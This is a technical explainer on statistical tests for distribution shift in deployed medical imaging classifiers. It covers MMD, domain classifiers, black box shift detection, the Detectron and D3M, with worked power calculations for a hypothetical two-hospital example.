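If the two distributions are the same, inputs are on average as similar across the samples as within them, so the terms cancel except for chance differences. For example, κ could be 1 when two scans have the same flag status and 0 otherwise. Two random scans from A match with probability 0.7048, two from B with probability 0.5072, and one from each with probability 0.5384, so MMD² is 0.7048 + 0.5072 − 2 × 0.5384 = 0.1352. A permutation test gives the p-value.

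The classifier two-sample test trains a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell source inputs from target inputs, then tests it on inputs not used in training. If the two distributions are identical, no domain classifier can do better than chance, and with equal numbers of source and target inputs, its number of correct answers follows the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) used a more sensitive statistic, the domain classifier's average output on source images minus its average output on target images, and computed the p-value with a permutation test. This statistic reflects the domain classifier's confidence in its answers, which a count of correct answers does not.

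Training a domain classifier uses up data, which is a serious problem when the sample is small. Suppose B supplies ten scans and A another ten, and the user trains on half of each and tests on the rest. To detect a change with a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level, the classifier must label at least nine of the ten test scans correctly. The only change at B is that 60% of scans are diseased instead of 20%, so the best possible rule is to guess "B" for every diseased scan and "A" for every healthy one. This rule is right for 60% of B's scans and 80% of A's. It gets nine or more out of ten only 14% of the time, and a network trained on ten images will do much worse.

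### Testing the classifier's own outputs

Lipton and colleagues proposed black box shift detection, which runs a two-sample test on the deployed classifier's outputs. It requires no new training or access to the classifier's internals, and it suits label shift particularly well. If only label shift has occurred, every class in the target also occurs in the source, and the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible, then the predicted class frequencies change if and only if the true ones do. The confusion matrix records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. With two classes, it is invertible if both occur in the source and the classifier flags them at different rates.

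Since the classifier flags 70% of diseased scans and 5% of healthy ones, its flag rate under label shift is 5% + 65% × π, where π is the disease prevalence. A change in prevalence always changes the flag rate, but by only 65% as much, so the 40-point rise in disease prevalence at B appears as a 26-point rise in the flag rate. With a better classifier, the flag rate would reflect more of the change. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues found that training the classifier further increased the test's power, nearly to that of an ideal test that used the true labels.

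If hospital A's flag rate is known to be 18%, the number of flags among n scans from an unchanged environment follows a binomial distribution. For ten scans, the chance of at least five flags is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.18^k × 0.82^(10−k), summed over k = 5 to 10,

which is 2.1%. Raising the alarm at four flags would increase this to 8.8%, above the 5% level, so the test has to wait for five. Replacing 0.18 with B's flag rate of 0.44 gives the power of 47% mentioned earlier. The table repeats the calculation for larger samples, and for a hospital where prevalence is exactly 40%, the point beyond which a label shift becomes harmful.

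| Scans | Flags needed for an alarm | False alarm probability | Power at B (60% diseased) | Power at 40% diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.1% | 47% | 17% |
| 20 | 8 | 1.8% | 72% | 26% |
| 30 | 10 | 3.2% | 91% | 46% |
| 50 | 15 | 2.7% | 98.5% | 61% |

A test on fifty scans is therefore nearly certain to detect B's shift, but would miss a shift at the edge of the tolerance almost 40% of the time. Ten scans also can't show that flags have become rarer. Even if nothing has changed, the classifier has a 14% chance of flagging none of them, so even zero flags wouldn't count as evidence of a drop.

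Black box shift detection has no such guarantee for other shifts. Lipton and colleagues point out that a change in the outputs proves a change in the inputs, but the inputs can change without changing the outputs, because different inputs can produce the same output. For example, a hospital might have a disease rate of 37% and a poor scanner that blurs the images, so that the classifier misses 60% of diseased scans and still flags 5% of healthy ones. It would flag 18% of scans overall, the same as at A, but its error would be 25%. A test on the flags can't detect this change, however many scans the hospital collects. A test on the full scores might detect it, and a test on the images probably would.

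### The 2019 benchmark

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They simulated ten kinds of shift. Three added random noise at different strengths, and three made geometric changes (rotating, moving and zooming) at different strengths. Another removed some or all images of one class, and another made adversarial changes, slight alterations computed to mislead a classifier. The last two combined geometric changes with changes in class frequencies. The table gives the share of these shifts that each method detected at the 5% level.

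| What the test compares | Test | 10 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities for all classes | KS with Bonferroni | 19% | 47% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's predicted class | Chi-squared | 3% | 12% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | KS with Bonferroni | 3% | 26% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features of an untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 40% | 43% | 61% | not run |
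| Output of a domain classifier | Binomial | 1% | 11% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's probabilities (its softmax outputs) gave the best results overall. Keeping only the most probable class reduced detection from 47% to 12% at 50 inputs. The scores at hospital B are therefore worth testing as well as the flags. The domain classifier's 1% detection rate at ten inputs fits the calculation above, since it had only half of those inputs to learn from.

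These averages cover shifts with very different detection rates. With 50 inputs, the softmax test caught 70% of the strongest geometric changes but only 3% of the weakest noise. It caught 7% of the class removals. Removing a class is a label shift, which suits black box shift detection, but each class makes up only about a tenth of these data, so even removing one completely changes the class frequencies by 10 points, compared with 40 at hospital B. The Bonferroni correction for ten outputs also reduces the test's power. With 10,000 inputs, the test detected 70% of the removals.

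*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduced part of the benchmark, with detection rates that differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. Its results by type of shift show how much detection depends on what the test compares. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, KS tests on raw pixels or random projections of them detected none of the adversarial shifts, and MMD detected 7%. The softmax test of Rabanser and colleagues had detected 83% of adversarial shifts at the same sample size, averaged over both image sets. Adversarial changes barely alter the pixels but are designed to alter the outputs, so a test on outputs has an advantage.

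Two of the real shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected did no harm. One was between object photographs taken from different angles. The other was between the official training and test images of MNIST, a division that researchers had treated as random. The sixes in the training part lean slightly to the right, while those in the test part are more open and centred. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of the sixes gave a smallest p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels. To check for harm, Rabanser and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy on the images that a domain classifier most confidently assigned to the target, which requires labels for those images. By this check the MNIST shift was harmless, despite overwhelming evidence that it existed.

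### Features from pretrained networks

More recent work replaces the benchmark's autoencoders with large networks pretrained on other images. Training these networks uses none of the target sample, which helps when that sample is small. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared tests on a classifier's outputs with MMD tests on features from such networks, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

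Output tests were better at detecting changes in prevalence. Feature tests caught fewer than half of those changes on average, even with 1,000 images. But feature tests were better at detecting changes in scanner or in the proportion of women. In chest X-rays, output tests detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women. In mammography with 250 exams, output tests detected 25% of the scanner changes, while feature tests detected at least 80%, unless the network had random weights.

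The choice of network mattered most for subtle shifts. Self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, did better than networks trained to sort everyday photographs into labelled categories. With 250 X-rays, tests using self-supervised features detected 85% of sex shifts on average. A self-supervised network trained only on everyday photographs sometimes did better than one trained on medical images, particularly with small samples.

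Since nobody knows the kind of shift in advance, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend running both tests with a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every shift more than 80% of the time. At hospital B, giving half of the 5% significance level to a feature test would leave 2.5% for the test on flags, which would lose little power. With ten scans, five flags are still enough for an alarm. With 50, the requirement rises from 15 flags to 16 and the power falls from 98.5% to 97%.

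The method is also meant to identify the kind of shift. It estimates the target's prevalence, resamples the reference data to match, and tests again. If the features no longer differ significantly, it attributes the whole shift to prevalence. With 500 images, it correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts. This step is much less reliable with a small sample, because a test on fifty scans could easily fail to detect a change of scanner, and the method would then report a pure prevalence shift.

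In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used two public chest X-ray classifiers to demonstrate a drawback of sensitive features. They altered images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images. An MMD test on the classifiers' internal features detected a change in 97% of cases, and an MMD test on their outputs detected one in 52%.

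They then changed the features directly, choosing directions that the classifiers' final layer ignores. Every output stayed the same to within rounding error, so the change could not affect any diagnosis. The feature test still detected a change in all six trials, while the output test detected none. Output tests can also detect changes that feature tests miss. With two other networks, Badea and colleagues shifted all the outputs by a fixed amount. The output test detected the larger shifts every time, and the feature test missed them all.

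Few of these results involve samples as small as hospital B's. The smallest samples Roschewitz and colleagues tried were 100 single images or 50 mammography exams of four images each. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* used groups of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs, with features from networks pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained further on the source. In its main example, the Cramér-von Mises test, which resembles the KS test but adds up the squared gaps between the two samples over all values instead of taking the largest gap, had a consistently high detection rate even with 16 images. But the shift was large, cutting the classifier's accuracy from 98% to 84%. The comparison also covers only shifted images, so it doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

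Koch and colleagues published detection rates for the range of interest here. They trained domain classifiers on photographs of the retina, then tested target samples from a single subgroup of patients or images.

| Target sample contains only | 10 images | 30 images | 50 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 36% | 85% | 97% | 100% |
| One ethnic group (average) | 39% | 63% | 72% | 84% |
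| Images of merely adequate quality | 14% | 29% | 47% | 81% |
| Women | 6% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

These rates are much higher than the 2019 benchmark's 1% for a domain classifier with ten inputs, but each domain classifier here had first trained on 1,000 images from the source and another 1,000 from the target. Those images needed no labels, but hospital B has only 50 images in total. KS tests on the deployed classifier's outputs, the method in the study that needed no target images for training, are more relevant to B. They detected fewer shifts overall than the domain classifier but matched it for patients with other eye diseases, where both methods detected the shift every time with samples as small as 100 images.

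Studies disagree about how well MMD works. Koch and colleagues found it clearly weaker than a domain classifier, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues found it strong for changes in scanner and patient mix. The features probably explain much of this disagreement. Koch and colleagues trained theirs specifically for the test, on a limited number of images, while Roschewitz and colleagues took theirs from pretrained networks. Kore and colleagues found that adding an autoencoder's features to the classifier's outputs improved detection only slightly. With 4,000 X-rays, a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to raise an alarm in their study, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65, and they could not explain the difference. A hospital can't assume that a test will be equally sensitive to different changes of the same size.

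### Misleading alarms

Reusing training data as the reference sample can cause a false alarm. Neural networks often fit their training scans almost perfectly and give them scores close to 0 or 1, while new scans from the same hospital get less extreme scores. A KS test that compares the scores of training scans from hospital A with those of new scans will therefore find a difference even if the new scans also come from A. Fitting a reduction such as PCA to the reference sample and then using that sample in the test causes the same problem, because the reduction fits the reference sample better than the target sample. It is safest to use separate source data for training the classifier, fitting the reduction and running the test.

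Badea and colleagues could not fully separate the last two, so they ran their whole procedure on unaltered images. It raised 7 false alarms in 120 trials, or 6%, close to the intended 5%. Hospital A could run the same check before sending its classifier to B. It would draw many samples of 50 from its own held-out scans, test each as if it came from a new hospital, and count the false alarms.

Repeated scans of the same patients also cause false alarms. In simulations of clustered data, *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) found that standard tests that ignored the clusters rejected a true null hypothesis up to 14% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Permutation tests that accounted for the clusters brought the rate back to about 5%. For hospital B, this means shuffling patients instead of scans, so that all of one person's scans move together. Roschewitz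 and colleagues did this with their mammograms, keeping one exam per patient and shuffling whole exams of four images.

Shuffling patients makes the test valid, but correlated scans still carry less information than independent ones. If each patient contributes m scans and the results of two scans from one patient have correlation ρ, then n scans carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent scans. With four scans per patient and a correlation of 0.5, B's 50 scans are equivalent to only 20 independent ones. According to the earlier table, this would reduce the power at B's flag rate from 98.5% to roughly 72%.

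With a large sample, by contrast, the test can raise an alarm over a real change that is too small to matter. Suppose disease prevalence rises from 20% to 22%. The flag rate then rises from 18% to 19.3%, and the error from 10% to 10.5%, well within the 5-point tolerance. With 50 scans, the test on flags raises the alarm less than 5% of the time. With 10,000, it does so about 95% of the time. The user should therefore look at the estimated size of the change as well as the p-value. If the classifier flags 19.3% of 10,000 scans, the 95% confidence interval for the flag rate runs from 18.5% to 20.1%. This excludes 18% but puts the rise at about 2 points at most.

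## Testing for harm through disagreement between models

Two-sample tests can flag changes that make little difference to the classifier. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives an example using MNIST's handwritten digits. Blacking out the corners of every image lowers a small network's accuracy only from 98.5% to 98.1%, because the digits are in the middle. But a KS test on the average brightness of ten original and ten altered images detects the change 98% of the time. A more useful test would account for what the classifier has learned to ignore. One way is to train other models and see how easily they can disagree with the classifier.

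### From disagreement to harm

Suppose hospital A trains a second classifier, a challenger, to be as accurate as the first on A's scans but to give different answers on as many of B's 50 scans as possible. If the two classifiers differ on only a few of B's scans, A's data largely determine a classifier's answers there. If they differ on 20 of the 50 and the challenger is still accurate on A's scans, A's data are compatible with two very different sets of answers at B.

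With two classes, exactly one of the two models is wrong about each scan they disagree on. Their error rates on the 50 scans therefore add up to at least 40%, so at least one of them errs on 20% or more, compared with about 10% for each at A. This doesn't show which model has got worse. There is some reason to suspect the challenger, because it was trained to contradict the classifier as well as to be accurate.

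Ginsberg and colleagues turn the argument into a definition by calling a covariate shift harmful if there are two or more models that all have a low loss on the source but are more likely to disagree with each other on the target than on the source. The definition doesn't include the classifier's error on the target or a tolerance, so a shift can be harmful by this definition without raising the error.

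The approach relies on models being accurate beyond the exact kinds of input they trained on. In one experiment, Ginsberg and colleagues trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees, and its accuracy was nearly the same at every angle they tried between −5 and 85 degrees. A challenger of the same type, trained in the same way on the same data, should learn the same tolerance for rotation. It should therefore be harder for the challenger to contradict the classifier on a digit rotated by 30 degrees than on one rotated by 120.

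### How the Detectron works

Ginsberg and colleagues' test, the Detectron, adapts an algorithm that Goldwasser and others published in 2020. The original algorithm trains a series of challengers so that a classifier can decline to answer wherever one of them disagrees with it. It handles only two classes, has no protection against overfitting, and in effect copies the source dataset once for every example in it.

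Each challenger in the Detectron starts as a copy of the deployed classifier and trains further on two sets of data at once. On the source training data, it learns the true labels as usual. On the target sample, it learns to give any label except the classifier's. If there are N classes and g_c(x) is the probability that the challenger gives to class c, the disagreement loss for an input x is

loss(x) = −1/(N − 1) × Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except the classifier's answer.

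With two classes, this flips the label, so if the classifier flagged a scan, the challenger trains on it as a healthy one. With more classes, the loss is lowest when the challenger spreads its probability evenly over all the other classes. The more obvious method, maximizing the ordinary loss for the classifier's answer, makes training unstable because that loss has no upper limit. For models such as decision trees, which can't train on the disagreement loss directly, the user adds N − 1 copies of each target input, where N is the number of classes. Each copy has a different label that the classifier didn't choose and a weight of 1/(N − 1).

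Training must prioritize correct answers on the source data, or the challenger would contradict the classifier everywhere and the result would mean nothing. The Detectron therefore gives each target input a weight of 1/(sample size + 1). For hospital B's 50 scans the weight is 1/51, so contradicting the classifier on all 50 counts for 50/51, slightly less than one correct answer on a scan from A. Maximizing this weighted total would never sacrifice a correct answer at A for contradictions at B. Actual training minimizes a loss based on probabilities, so this holds only roughly. As a further safeguard, training stops when the challenger's accuracy on source validation data falls more than 5 points below the classifier's.

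A single challenger may disagree with the classifier in only one way. The user therefore sets aside the inputs on which they disagree and trains another challenger on the rest, repeating this until no inputs are left or there are five challengers. The disagreement rate is the share of the target sample on which at least one challenger disagrees with the classifier.

To find the normal disagreement rate, the user repeats the whole procedure on 100 random samples of the same size from held-out source data. The threshold is the 95% quantile of these 100 rates, and the Detectron raises an alarm if the target's rate is higher. Suppose 95 of the 100 ensembles disagree with the classifier on at most 12 of 50 scans from hospital A. The Detectron then raises an alarm for hospital B if an ensemble trained on B's scans disagrees with the classifier on 13 or more.

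The Detectron needs calibration because it counts contradictions on the same inputs it trains on. A flexible network can memorize a few scans, which inflates the contradiction rate, but the calibration samples go through identical training, so their rates are inflated too. Ginsberg and colleagues also prove that a simpler design is valid, in which challengers train on one part of the target sample and contradictions are counted on the other. They rejected it because a sample of ten is too small to divide.

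With 100 calibration rounds, the threshold is slightly too low. Five of the calibration rates can lie above it, so if there are no ties, the rate for a new sample from the source has a 6 in 101 (5.9%) chance of exceeding it. To keep the false alarm rate within 5%, a user can apply the formula for permutation tests and raise the alarm only if at most four of the 100 calibration rates match or exceed the observed one, which gives a p-value of at most 5/101.

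A second version of the test uses entropy. For each input, it averages the probabilities from the classifier and its challengers and computes

entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over all classes c,

where p_c is the average probability of class c. If every model gives a scan a 90% chance of disease, the entropy is 0.33. If the challengers pull the average down to 40%, it is 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. A KS test compares the target's entropies with those from the calibration rounds, and the user sets the cut-off for its p-value by calibration as well. This version can register challengers that weaken an answer without overturning it.

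The Detectron is not particularly well suited to detecting hospital B's shift. This is a label shift, so B's scans are all of types that also occur at A, and only the mix is new. Suppose that challengers can contest 40% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones at either hospital. They would then contest 16% of A's scans and 28% of B's. If each scan counts independently, the disagreement test with 50 scans needs 13 contested scans for an alarm and has a power of 67%, compared with 98.5% for the simple test on flags. If challengers could contest both classes equally often, the disagreement rate would be the same at both hospitals, and the test would have no real power even though the error has doubled.

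### Power with 10, 20 and 50 inputs

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the Detectron on three shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new photographs collected in much the same way as the original CIFAR-10 test images. The two sets look alike, but the classifier's accuracy was 87% on the old images and 77% on the new ones. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of lymph node tissue, some of which contain cancer. The source images came from three hospitals, and the target images, which have visibly higher contrast, came from another. Accuracy fell from 93% to 81%. The UCI Heart Disease data describe patients by nine measurements, such as age and blood pressure. The source patients came from Cleveland and Hungary, and the target patients came from Switzerland and Long Beach. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.70 for a model built from decision trees, and from 0.85 to 0.42 for a neural network.

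The table gives the power at the 5% level, measured on 100 random target samples of each size. The three figures in each cell are for samples of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23%, 40%, 74% | 10%, 11%, 13% | 2%, 0%, 32% |
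| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33%, 52%, 68% | 14%, 26%, 82% | 13%, 32%, 64% |
| Black box shift detection | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% | 13%, 22%, 46% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 5%, 3%, 4% | 16%, 40%, 89% | 11%, 36%, 66% |
| Domain classifier | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% | 15%, 51%, 98% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24%, 10%, 5% | 42%, 62%, 69% | 9%, 12%, 27% |
| H-divergence | 2%, 5%, 4% | 3%, 7%, 23% | 15%, 26%, 37% |

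An ordinary ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starts but not trained to disagree. The relative Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. H-divergence compares how well generative models fit the source, the target and a mixture of the two.

The Detectron's advantage is clearest on Camelyon17 with ten inputs, where its power was 97% and the best alternative's was 42%. On heart disease with ten inputs, the Detectron's entropy version reached 45% and the best alternatives 15%. On CIFAR-10.1 with ten inputs, the lead was only 37% to 33%. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. With 50 inputs, the lead grew to 92% to 74%, which chance is unlikely to explain.

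Comparing the Detectron with ordinary ensembles shows what training for disagreement adds. On Camelyon17 with ten inputs, this training raised the power of the entropy test from 14% to 97%. On CIFAR-10.1 with 10 or 20 inputs, it made little difference because ordinary ensembles already disagreed more on the new photographs. The heart disease results are harder to interpret because the Detectron and the domain classifier used decision trees, while the other methods used neural networks.

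Some of the alternatives to the Detectron may not have been working properly. The power of MMD on CIFAR-10.1 fell from 24% to 5% as the sample grew, although more data should increase it. Ginsberg and colleagues tried to improve H-divergence after talking to its inventors, but it still did badly. Their benchmark also lacks an MMD test on features from a large self-supervised network, which later work on medical images found effective for detecting changes of scanner, so the Detectron's lead is only over the alternatives available in 2022.

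Another weakness of the heart disease figures is that the held-out source data cover only about 120 patients. Calibration samples of 50 overlap a great deal and resemble each other more than fresh samples would, which makes the threshold too low. A rough calculation that treats each patient's contribution as independent gives a real false alarm probability of about 15% with 50 inputs and between 6% and 7% with ten. The figure of 45% at ten inputs is therefore more trustworthy than the 100% at 50.

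Simpler methods also caught up with the Detectron on the larger samples. On heart disease, the domain classifier matched it at 40 inputs, and several other methods did at 100. Projection norm, which predicts the error itself, had a power of 39% on CIFAR-10.1 with 50 inputs and needed about 500 to reach 99%. In the code that Ginsberg and colleagues published, the summary table has the wrong headings, so the CIFAR-10.1 results at three sample sizes look like results on three data sets.

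Calibration takes up most of the Detectron's computing time. Training five challengers for CIFAR-10 took under two minutes on one graphics processor, according to Ginsberg, so 100 rounds would take a little over three hours. Hospital A can do the calibration before it sends the classifier anywhere, but has to repeat it for each sample size.

### Alarms over harmless shifts

All three shifts in the benchmark reduce performance, so a test that flagged any change at all, even blacked-out corners, would score perfectly. The benchmark therefore measures how well the Detectron detects harmful shifts, but not whether it can tell them from benign ones.

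In the experiments, the 5% level limits false alarms only when nothing has changed, because the null hypothesis is that source and target have the same distribution, and all the calibration samples come from the source. It doesn't limit alarms for a benign shift, where the alarm rate depends on how easily challengers can disagree with the classifier on the new inputs. By contrast, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a null hypothesis that includes benign shifts.

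There is some evidence that challengers tend to disagree with the classifier on inputs it gets wrong. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, Ginsberg and colleagues trained up to ten challengers in turn and measured the classifier's accuracy on the images that none of them had contested. This accuracy rose with the number of challengers on both data sets, so the contested images included a disproportionate share of the classifier's mistakes. However, the evidence comes from a single pair of data sets, and the classifier's error really was higher on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10.

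The test can also raise false alarms. Ginsberg points out that training a sufficiently flexible model to disagree on the target amounts to training a domain classifier. For the digits with black corners, a large network could keep all its answers on normal images but learn to contradict the classifier on every image with black corners, even though the classifier still classifies those images correctly. Starting each challenger from the classifier and training it only briefly prevents this. With longer training, challengers disagree with the classifier on everything, even new samples from the source. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping while the challengers disagree with it on only about half of a source sample.

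The same shift can also set off an alarm for one model family and not for another, even when the data and true labels are unchanged. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane whose true classes are separated by a quadratic curve. They consider two groups of new points, one near the training data and one farther away. If the models can draw only straight lines, challengers disagree with the classifier on neither group. Quadratic challengers disagree with it only on the far group, and more flexible ones disagree with it on both.

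Hospital A can check for false alarms of this kind with its own labelled scans. In the earlier example with two scanners, samples taken only from A's new scanner represent a benign shift, because the classifier makes fewer errors on them. A would run the Detectron on many such samples and count the alarms. A high count would mean that the test reacts to the change of scanner rather than to errors. A low count would be encouraging, but the classifier trained on both of A's scanners, so the result might not hold if B uses a third type.

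False alarms can hurt patients. Ginsberg and colleagues note that if the Detectron led one hospital to reject a classifier that others were using, patients there might receive worse care.

### D3M, a test without training data

The Detectron needs A's training data and B's scans in the same place, which privacy rules may forbid. It also requires training new networks for each new target sample. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that avoids both requirements. Krishnan worked on both D3M and the Detectron.

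An ordinary network computes one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities. D3M requires a different kind of classifier, so Nguyen and colleagues replace the network's last layer with a variational Bayesian layer, which gives each score a bell curve whose width represents the model's uncertainty about that score. Training rewards probability on the correct label and penalizes bell curves that stray far from a standard one. The classifier picks the class with the highest average probability over many random draws of the scores.

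For calibration, the user draws 1,000 samples with replacement from held-out source inputs, each the same size as the planned target sample. For every input in a sample, D3M draws a set of scores from the bell curves, converts them to probabilities, and picks a label at random according to those probabilities. It then computes the share of inputs whose random label differs from the classifier's answer. D3M repeats this 5,000 times for each sample and keeps the highest share, the maximum disagreement rate. The 1,000 maximum rates form the reference distribution.

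When the target sample arrives, D3M computes the sample's maximum disagreement rate in the same way and raises the alarm if the rate is at or above the chosen quantile of the reference distribution. This involves only running the network and drawing random numbers, so Hospital A could send B the classifier and a threshold and keep all its patient data. However, A would have to build or convert its classifier to use the new layer, then validate it again. The method doesn't work with decision trees.

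The random draws in D3M are much weaker challengers than the Detectron's. A Detectron challenger is a whole model that has to fit the source data while disagreeing with the classifier. D3M draws each scan's label independently, so a set of 50 labels need not correspond to any sensible rule for reading scans. At the standard setting, the chance that a random label differs from the classifier's answer is 1 minus the classifier's confidence in that answer. If this chance is 10% for each of 50 scans, the highest number of disagreements among 5,000 draws is typically 14, and if it is 20%, typically 21. In practice, D3M therefore mainly tests whether the classifier has become less confident on average. Nguyen and colleagues chose random labels because draws from the last layer alone mostly agreed with the classifier.

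The theory covers an idealized version of the test, which searches every model with low source error for the one that disagrees with the classifier most. It assumes two classes, a single correct label for each input that is the same in both environments, and a family of models that includes the correct labelling. Under these assumptions, harm implies disagreement, because if the classifier's error has risen, the correct labelling is a model with low source error that disagrees with the classifier more often on the target than on the source.

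An alarm is evidence of harm only if the reverse also holds, and the proof of the reverse establishes nothing useful. Lemma A.1 requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is an error rate on the source and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between source and target (the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event). Disagreement between the two models is one such event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The condition can therefore be met only if κ and ε are both 0, which means that the source and target are identical.

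Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the idealized test rarely raises the alarm under a shift without deterioration. However, they count a shift as such only if no eligible model disagrees with the classifier more often on the target than on the source. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover shifts that increase disagreement but leave the classifier's error unchanged, which are the most likely to cause a false alarm.

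The test can miss harm if another model already disagrees with the classifier often on the source. A classifier that errs on 10% of source inputs can disagree with an equally accurate model on up to 20% of them, if the two never err on the same input. Suppose such a model exists, and that on the target the classifier's error rises to 17% but no eligible model disagrees with it on more than 20% of inputs. The maximum disagreement has not increased, so the test has nothing to detect, even though error has risen by 7 points. By Theorem A.6, the test's power in such cases is at most on the order of the significance level, whatever the sample size. A more accurate classifier reduces this risk because it leaves less room for disagreement on the source.

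### How D3M performed

Nguyen and colleagues used the same three benchmarks. The table gives D3M's average power over ten runs, each with a newly trained model, and the standard deviation between runs.

| Target inputs | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% ± 10 | 89% ± 20 | 38% ± 19 |
| 20 | 45% ± 10 | 93% ± 5 | 25% ± 28 |
| 50 | 74% ± 12 | 99% ± 2 | 69% ± 33 |
| 100 | 91% ± 11 | 100% ± 0 | 93% ± 10 |
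| 200 | 99% ± 1 | 100% ± 0 | 99% ± 1 |

D3M's average power is similar to that of the Detectron's disagreement version, except on heart disease with 20 inputs, where D3M did much worse. The variation between training runs is a bigger concern. With 20 heart disease patients, the average power was 25% and the standard deviation 28 points, so some runs must have had almost no power and others a good deal. A hospital trains its classifier once and can't know which kind of run it has. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest larger samples. The Detectron paper gives only the variation between target samples, so it doesn't show how much the Detectron's power also depends on the training run.

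The comparison may also have used different significance levels for different methods. Nguyen and colleagues state that they used a 10% level for all experiments, but their figures for the Detectron and the other methods are identical, including the standard errors, to those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. The fourth version of the paper still contains this mismatch. Either the stated level is wrong or D3M was allowed twice the rate of false alarms. If the test statistic follows a bell curve, the Detectron's power of 37% on CIFAR-10.1 with ten inputs would rise to 51% at the 10% level, above D3M's 40%. The comparison also leaves out the Detectron's entropy version, which had a power of 88% on heart disease with 20 inputs.

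Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings separately for each sample size, partly by looking for high detection rates on the shifted data, which makes their power figures optimistic. Hospital A can't choose settings this way because it has no examples, labelled or unlabelled, of the shift that B will bring. Nguyen and colleagues also counted only runs in which the false alarm rate on new source data was below 10%. This is a reasonable precaution, and A could follow it by rejecting any calibration that fails the same check.

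The figures for the older methods are the same as before, so this comparison does not count as a replication of the Detectron's results. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025), by other researchers, adopts the Detectron over MMD with a learned kernel and H-divergence for samples of fewer than 100 inputs, on the grounds that it needs little tuning and performs best with so little data. The benchmark supports the performance claim for harmful shifts, except for the near tie on CIFAR-10.1 at the smallest sample sizes.

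D3M's most relevant results come from hospital admissions, because that data includes a benign shift. It covers more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicts death within 14 days from about 900 features, such as laboratory results from the first 48 hours. Nguyen and colleagues tested samples of 200 patients at the 5% level. They first trained a model on admissions up to mid-2017 and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the methods it was compared with.

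They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on samples with a growing share of patients over 85. The model's performance fell clearly as that share rose, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best alternatives. This result is weak evidence for D3M in particular, since all the methods succeeded. The shift was also very large, as 0.8% of the younger group died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the older one.

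The years without an alarm are more informative, and they are the only direct evidence here that a disagreement test can avoid flagging a real but benign change. But they cover only one gradual drift in one data set. A test of average confidence would also raise no alarm if the drift did not change confidence. Another benign shift might change it, such as a new scanner whose images make the classifier less confident but no less accurate. The samples were also four times as large as hospital B's.

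### Harm that both tests miss

Neither test can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If B's doctors apply a stricter definition of the disease to scans just like A's, the classifier and its challengers still follow A's definition. The disagreement rate then has the same distribution as in calibration, and the chance of an alarm stays at about 5% however much the error rises. Nguyen and colleagues assume that this case does not occur, and Ginsberg leaves methods for label shift and concept shift to future work. Unlabelled data can reveal a change in the inputs, which label shift usually causes too, so Ginsberg's statement that such data can reveal only covariate shift is imprecise.

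Both tests can also miss harm when the inputs do change. At the hospital whose scanner blurs its images, the classifier flags as many scans as at A but makes far more errors. If the blur is visible, a Detectron challenger can learn to treat blurred scans differently, and the test may raise an alarm. But if blurred scans of diseased patients look just like A's healthy scans, a challenger can't call them diseased without also giving wrong answers at A, which its training discourages. It therefore makes the same errors as the classifier, and the test misses the harm. D3M also misses it if the classifier is as confident about these scans as about scans of healthy patients.

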